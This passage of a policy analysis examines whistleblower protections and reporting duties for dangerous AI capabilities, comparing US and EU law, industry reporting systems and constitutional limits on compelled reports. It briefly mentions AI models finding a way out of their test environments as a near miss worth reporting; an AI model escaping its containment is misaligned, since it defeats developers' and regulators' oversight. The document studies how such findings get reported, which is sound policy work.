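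Since November 2025, people with a professional connection to an AI provider have been able to report directly to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A developer could easily release a model before the office gives feedback.

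The tool accepts some reports that the directive does not protect. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes the AI Office as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer could therefore report a finding about a lawful capability, but she would have to rely mainly on the office's promise of confidentiality. So would employees in California, who can use the tool but are not protected from retaliation under EU law. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, gave the Commission some advice on the tool's policies, so it is not a fully independent judge of the tool, though it acknowledges that enforcement is unproven.

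The directive also protects people who go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. SB 53 and the federal bill have no equivalent. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he posted a resignation letter on X that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Neither American measure would protect an employee who disclosed confidential test results in such a letter.

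### Contractors and hired evaluators

AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models, but American law gives these people the least whistleblower protection. The California legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer for years could argue in court that she was an employee, but most evaluators could not.

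| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful dangers | If they result from a catastrophic risk | If the company failed to respond appropriately | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| Which employees | For dangers, covered employees only | All, including former employees | All, including former employees |
| Independent contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff of an evaluation firm | No | No | Probably |
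| Disclosure to the public | No | No | Under certain conditions |

The federal bill would cover an individual who contracts directly with a developer, but not someone who works for an evaluation firm. The firm has little reason to punish an employee for exposing the developer, but the developer does, and it can cut off the firm's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

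Congress has dealt with a narrow definition of protected employees before. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, it passed a law that Grassley helped write, protecting employees of public companies who report fraud. He and Senator Patrick Leahy later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

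The EU directive avoids much of this problem. It protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as the organizations they work for. It forbids retaliation, including cancelling a contract for services. If an evaluator reported a breach of the AI Act and the developer then cancelled her firm's contract, the developer would have to prove it had a good reason.

### Confidentiality agreements and other secrets

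In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign exit terms that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. After press coverage that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. Sayidali and colleagues note that the terms changed because of publicity, as the law had offered him little protection.

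SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Rights under the EU directive cannot be waived by contract either. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who made a protected disclosure. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) cites the chilling effect of these agreements as a reason for the bill.

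An unenforceable agreement can still frighten an employee who does not know this. Gitau and colleagues would therefore copy a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that makes it illegal to impede a report. Under that rule, the commission can act against a company over the wording of a contract without finding an employee whom the wording kept from reporting.

Trade-secret law is a separate obstacle, because test results and prompts can be trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosing a lawful capability unless the company failed to report it when it had a duty to. The EU directive similarly allows a person to disclose trade secrets if they reasonably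 believe this is necessary to reveal a breach.

None of these protections lets anyone disclose classified information freely. The directive leaves national secrecy laws in place, and in the United States an employee with classified test results must use an authorized channel, such as an inspector general. This could matter most for nuclear weapons, because American law treats much information about their design as secret even when a private person produces it. An engineer whose model gave a good answer about weapon design might not know whether she could legally show it to an official who lacks a security clearance.

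Export controls might also require an employee to get a licence before sending unpublished technical details to a foreign regulator such as the AI Office. A whistleblower law that restrains her employer would not excuse her from getting one. If the details are classified or export-controlled, she can lower the risk by leaving them out until an official explains how to send them.

### Reports made as part of the job

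In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because a sworn statement supporting a search warrant contained serious errors. He claimed that his superiors then punished him. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. It held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from employer discipline for what they say as part of their official duties.

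The First Amendment restricts the government, so this ruling does not apply to a private AI company. But courts have read a similar limit into some whistleblower statutes, reasoning that an employee whose job is to report problems is only doing that job when she reports one. Such a limit would exclude the people most likely to discover a dangerous capability. California's general whistleblower statute expressly protects a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's duties. SB 53's section on dangers has no such provision. A court would still have good reason not to add the limit, because the section covers only people whose job involves these risks and, with the limit, would protect almost nobody.

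If Congress put government evaluators inside AI companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, reporting would be part of their official duties, so they would have little constitutional protection under *Garcetti*. They would have to rely on the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress amended in 2012 to cover disclosures made in the normal course of an employee's work.

If a legislature required individual employees to report, reporting would become part of their jobs. Under a statute that doesn't protect reports made as part of an employee's job, the new duty could remove the protection employees had when reporting was voluntary. A law that creates such a duty should therefore state that required reports are protected too.

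### Should employees have a duty of their own?

The best argument for an individual duty to report is that it helps an employee resist pressure to stay silent. If the law requires her to report, a manager who asks her to withhold a result is asking her to commit an offence, and she can refuse without seeming disloyal. If she only has a right to report, her colleagues may blame her for choosing to use it. A company would also find it harder to hide a capability if each of the 20 people who knew about it risked a penalty. Some people in industry already have personal legal duties, such as the officers of nuclear suppliers under Part 21.

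A junior engineer may see one alarming score without knowing that a later test contradicted it, or that the company has already told the government. Investigators could also find it easier to prove that she opened a file than that an executive understood it, so the penalty for not reporting might fall on the person with the least power to fix the problem. If she had helped build a prohibited model, her report could incriminate her.

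Individual reporting duties could also overwhelm the agency. If companies sent 120 reports a year, and 50 employees knew of each finding and had to report it too, the agency would receive 6,000 more. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports sent through the AI Office's tool. Each would then have 2,000 a year, or about eight every working day, and most would be duplicates. The EU directive lets member states allow their authorities to prioritise serious breaches and close repetitive reports, but staff would still have to read the reports to identify the repetitive ones.

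The EPA relieves employees of their personal duty to report when their company has a proper internal procedure, and an AI law could use a similar approach to keep most of the benefit of a personal duty. It could require employees to report internally, make the company and a named senior officer responsible for telling the government, and give everyone a protected right to report outside the company. An engineer could then tell her manager that she had no choice about informing the responsible officer. If she forgot, ordinary workplace discipline would be enough, and prosecution could be reserved for people who falsify or destroy results.

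This arrangement is weakest when the responsible officer hides the finding. The government would then depend on an employee choosing to use her right, so it matters a great deal whom that right covers.

### The test case under whistleblower law

If the engineer works in California and her job includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, she can report the pathogen result to the attorney general or a federal authority. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Reasonable cause would be easier to show if the company were about to release the model without safeguards than if it had restricted access to it.

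If her job has nothing to do with such risks, California protects her only if she reports a violation. For instance, the company might have left the finding out of its summary to Cal OES, but few employees are likely to see that summary. In New York, she could be protected for reporting the danger itself. In the EU, she would have to connect the finding to a breach of the AI Act.

SB 53 does not protect the evaluation firm's staff from the developer, and the federal bill as written would not either. The EU directive would probably protect them and their firm if they reported a breach. All of these laws offer little protection to the unaffiliated researcher, because she has no working relationship with the developer of the downloadable model.

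## Whether reporting duties work, and what limits them

A duty to report dangerous capabilities gives a company a reason not to look for them, and an engineer can reveal only what someone has found. The company in the test case knows that its model can help a novice with a listed pathogen because someone tested it. If a bad result means notifying a government, delaying a release and creating evidence for future lawsuits, a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

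### A reason not to look

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this incentive mathematically. A firm sells a product without knowing how harmful it is, and can pay for a test to find out. Customers suffer the harm, so they pay less for a product they think is riskier. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm must publish any result it gets, while under voluntary disclosure it can publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never ran the test, so they will pay it more than they would if it disclosed a bad result.

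One of their examples, scaled up to 1,000 potential customers, involves a product that is worth $5 to 900 of them and $7 to the other 100. The product costs nothing to make. There is a 25% chance that it does $4 of harm to each buyer and a 75% chance that it does $6, so the expected harm is $5.50 per buyer. Testing the product would cost half of all firms $200 and the other half $1,000.

If disclosure is mandatory and a firm does not test, only the 100 most eager customers will buy, at $1.50 each, and the firm earns $150. If it tests and finds $4 of harm, it can sell to everyone at $1 and earn $1,000. If it finds $6 of harm, it can sell only to those 100 customers, at $1 each, and earns $100. Testing brings in 0.25 × $1,000 + 0.75 × $100 = $325 on average. That is $175 more than not testing, but the test costs at least $200, so no firm runs it.

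If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds $6 of harm stays silent. Customers know that some silent firms are hiding bad results, so they expect about $5.71 of harm from any silent firm. A silent firm therefore earns $129.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without a test | $150 | $129 |
| Earnings after a good result | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings after a bad result | $100 | $129 |
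| Average earnings with a test | $325 | $346 |
| Value of the test to the firm | $175 | $218 |
| Does a firm with a $200 test run it? | No | Yes |

Society also does slightly better under voluntary disclosure here, because more customers buy the products that turn out to be safer. But if the chance of the lower harm is 80% instead of 25%, firms with the $200 test run it under either rule, and mandatory disclosure is better because customers also learn about unfavorable test results. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple way to tell in general which rule is better.

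In the first example, neither rule produces a warning about a dangerous product. Under mandatory disclosure no firm tests, and under voluntary disclosure the firms with bad results hide them. A government that wants warnings would therefore gain nothing by letting companies stay silent. The model treats the amount of harm as fixed, so it leaves out the more serious loss from not testing. An AI developer that never tests can't discover a danger and respond by adding safeguards or delaying a release.

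### How to keep companies testing

A duty to test would remove the problem if regulators could enforce it perfectly. In the example, a firm subject to mandatory disclosure loses $25 by running the $200 test, so an expected penalty above $25 for skipping it would be enough to make the firm run it. But regulators rarely know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, and developers would have little reason to run any others.

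Another solution is to protect companies that report. Suppose the firm must send a bad result to an agency that keeps it confidential. Customers don't see the report, so the test is again worth $218 to the firm. The firm will run the test as long as it expects a bad report to cost it less than about $24 in paperwork, delays and legal risk.

Voluntary testing is less attractive to AI developers than to the seller in the example. The victims of a pandemic would mostly not be the developer's customers, so customers have less reason to reward a developer for proving that its model is safe. On the other hand, developers test many capabilities for commercial reasons. A company that wants to sell a model for finding software flaws has to know how well it finds them. The incentive not to test is probably strongest when a test has little commercial value, such as an expensive trial of whether novices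 can grow a pathogen.

In the model, if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, customers no longer need to know the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. But no AI company could pay for all the harm of a pandemic. The model also assumes that the government can use subpoenas and sworn testimony to find out what a firm knows. This is plausible for a formal evaluation with saved results, but much less so for an engineer's impression that an AI system has become unusually good at virology.

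There is some evidence that companies avoid creating damaging information. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that plaintiffs will use them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Both concern what companies write down after something goes wrong, so they are weaker evidence that a reporting duty would stop a developer from testing at all.

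### Evidence from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature on each industry, selected some of its reporting systems and classified them by features such as who reports and whether reporting is compulsory. They chose industries with well-developed systems, so their study can show how established systems differ but not how often they fail. They also did not compare the systems' costs with their benefits.

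Compulsory reporting produced a lot of information in some of these industries. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report send 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. There is also some evidence that it changes behavior. Kesari (2023, cited in Wei and Heim) found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies became more careful.

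The same research shows how companies exploit exceptions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Vague rules caused similar trouble for the federal regulator of car safety. When it was unclear which documents about defects the manufacturers had to hand over, they gave confusing answers and denied that defects existed. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

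These findings support giving a reporting duty a precise trigger and few exceptions. But a government could find it hard to tell whether an AI reporting duty was working. Kesari could measure the effect of breach reporting because victims complained, whereas a capability that stays hidden has no victims to complain.

Wei and Heim also found that serious accidents are too rare for an industry to learn everything it needs to know from them. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. Systems for reporting near misses are usually voluntary, and the best known is in aviation.

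### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to describe mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

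According to Wei and Heim, the system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year. They credit its success partly to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

When the railroad regulator copied the system, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality are therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

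AI developers could benefit from sharing near misses, since one company's model may well find the same way out of a test environment as another's. But they compete more fiercely over safety-relevant information than airlines do, and their workers have almost no unions, whereas aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs. Removing names from reports would also protect developers less than it protects pilots. There are thousands of pilots but only a few of the most capable models, so a report about one of those models could easily identify its developer.

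The FAA's main incentive, protecting pilots from penalties for their own mistakes, would not suit the engineer in the test case either. She has made no mistake and mainly needs protection from her employer.

A compulsory reporting system can still be lenient. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. The rules also require the removal of identifying details. An AI law could give employees the same protections while still penalizing a company that hid a finding.

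### Banks and suspicious activity

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. It generally has 30 days to file, and it must not tell the customer about the report. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over what it reports.

A bank can face a huge penalty for missing a suspicious transaction but almost never faces one for reporting an innocent transaction, so it has good reason to file a report whenever it is in doubt. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures that included not reporting suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that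 higher fines can make the reports less useful to investigators, because banks file so many that the important cases no longer stand out.

It is hard to tell how many of the reports are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. Among those that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute's members want lighter duties, and its figure understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search the database without contacting a bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2020 that about 72% of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations. That estimate includes routine reports of large cash transactions, but it still suggests that the system, though wasteful, has some use.

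An AI agency would receive far fewer reports, but developers could still respond to a vague trigger and a heavy fine by sending every test result they had, making the important ones hard to find. Those results would also be less useful than the banks' reports, which investigators can search for a suspect's name years later. Someone has to read and understand a report about a dangerous capability promptly. A sensible rule would require developers to identify their most worrying findings and explain why they matter.

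### Near misses and candid early reports

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. In September 2026 GovAI, a research organization, recommended making near-miss reports compulsory. It also recommended that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would be investigated independently. Developers would have to preserve specified data, improve their ability to trace an action to a particular agent, and plan repairs that regulators would check.

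Frontier Model Forum (2026), published by the developers' own industry body, argues that voluntary channels are generally better for reporting near misses, and that an overly broad duty could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The body's members would bear the cost of a duty, but the experience of banks gives the argument some support. Under a proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses.

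The railroads' experience suggests that a purely voluntary system might attract few developers. As a compromise, a legislature could require reports of a short list of serious near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment, and accept voluntary reports of others. Neither approach would cover the test case, so the legislature would have to list dangerous capabilities separately.

GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. A recent case shows why early reporting needs encouragement. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the breach of its government health portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A short first notice would avoid that delay, but a company may fear that its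 early guesses will look like admissions if they turn out to be wrong.

That fear is reasonable because, as Hoefer points out, plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a frank report. Thomas Butler, for instance, reported missing plague vials and went to prison for other offenses. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of litigation. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but legal uncertainty and fear of liability are also among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting.

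*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. Credits from an agency, like the leniency in the recent federal memo on cyber threats, would not stop private lawsuits. But Congress can limit the evidence used in such lawsuits, as it did when it barred the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from suits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts.

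But victims may struggle to prove those facts without the report, because a developer can delete its logs, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage. Protection for AI reports should therefore depend on the company preserving its test results and logs, as GovAI's recommendation on data would require. An injured person could then get the original records from the company, while its early and possibly mistaken explanation stayed out of court. Protection should also end if the company lied or left out something important.

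### The constitutional limit on compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak, and it protects companies too. Courts mainly use three tests for laws that compel speech:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's own product or service | The rule is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome |
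| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is reasonably tailored to it |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other rules that dictate what someone must say, including opinions | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Whether a reporting duty survives a court challenge depends largely on what it makes a company say. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that companies say whether their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court ruled that this forced companies to imply that they were morally responsible for a war. A law that made a developer call its own model "catastrophically dangerous" could fail for a similar reason, but one that required the developer to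 hand over a test score and describe how it ran the test would be much easier to defend.

A confidential report also burdens speech less than a public statement does, because the company does not have to deliver the government's message to its customers. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), another appeals court rejected a lawyer's claim that having to report clients' large cash payments on a tax form violated his right not to speak. The court reasoned that the form required only facts the government needed.

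Courts can strike down a reporting duty even when the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially give the state the names of their major donors. The case concerned freedom of association, but it also showed that a state may fail to keep reports secret, since California had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings online.

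The Ninth Circuit has also applied the First Amendment to reports on risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it found that a state law was probably unconstitutional in requiring online services to assess whether their designs might expose children to harmful content. The court reasoned that the requirement made companies give opinions about harmful content and recruited them to restrict it, even though companies had to give the assessments to the state only on request and the state had to keep them confidential. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, in reports the state would have published.

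An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are also speech, and that a report on whether they are dangerous is the same kind of opinion. The argument would be strongest against a duty to report on persuasion or misinformation, and weaker against a duty to report that novices completed a laboratory procedure with a model's help, because that is a fact about what a product does. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling government interest, so a narrow duty might survive even strict scrutiny.

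California requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compelled it to speak, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The decision was preliminary and concerned training data rather than danger, so it does not settle whether a duty to report capabilities would be constitutional. But the judge left in force a law that requires publication, which is harder to justify than requiring a confidential report.

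Legislators can reduce the remaining constitutional risk by requiring developers to report the test results, the test conditions and any safeguards that were switched off, and letting the agency decide how dangerous the model is. A developer could then dispute the agency's conclusion but would have no constitutional excuse to withhold the results.
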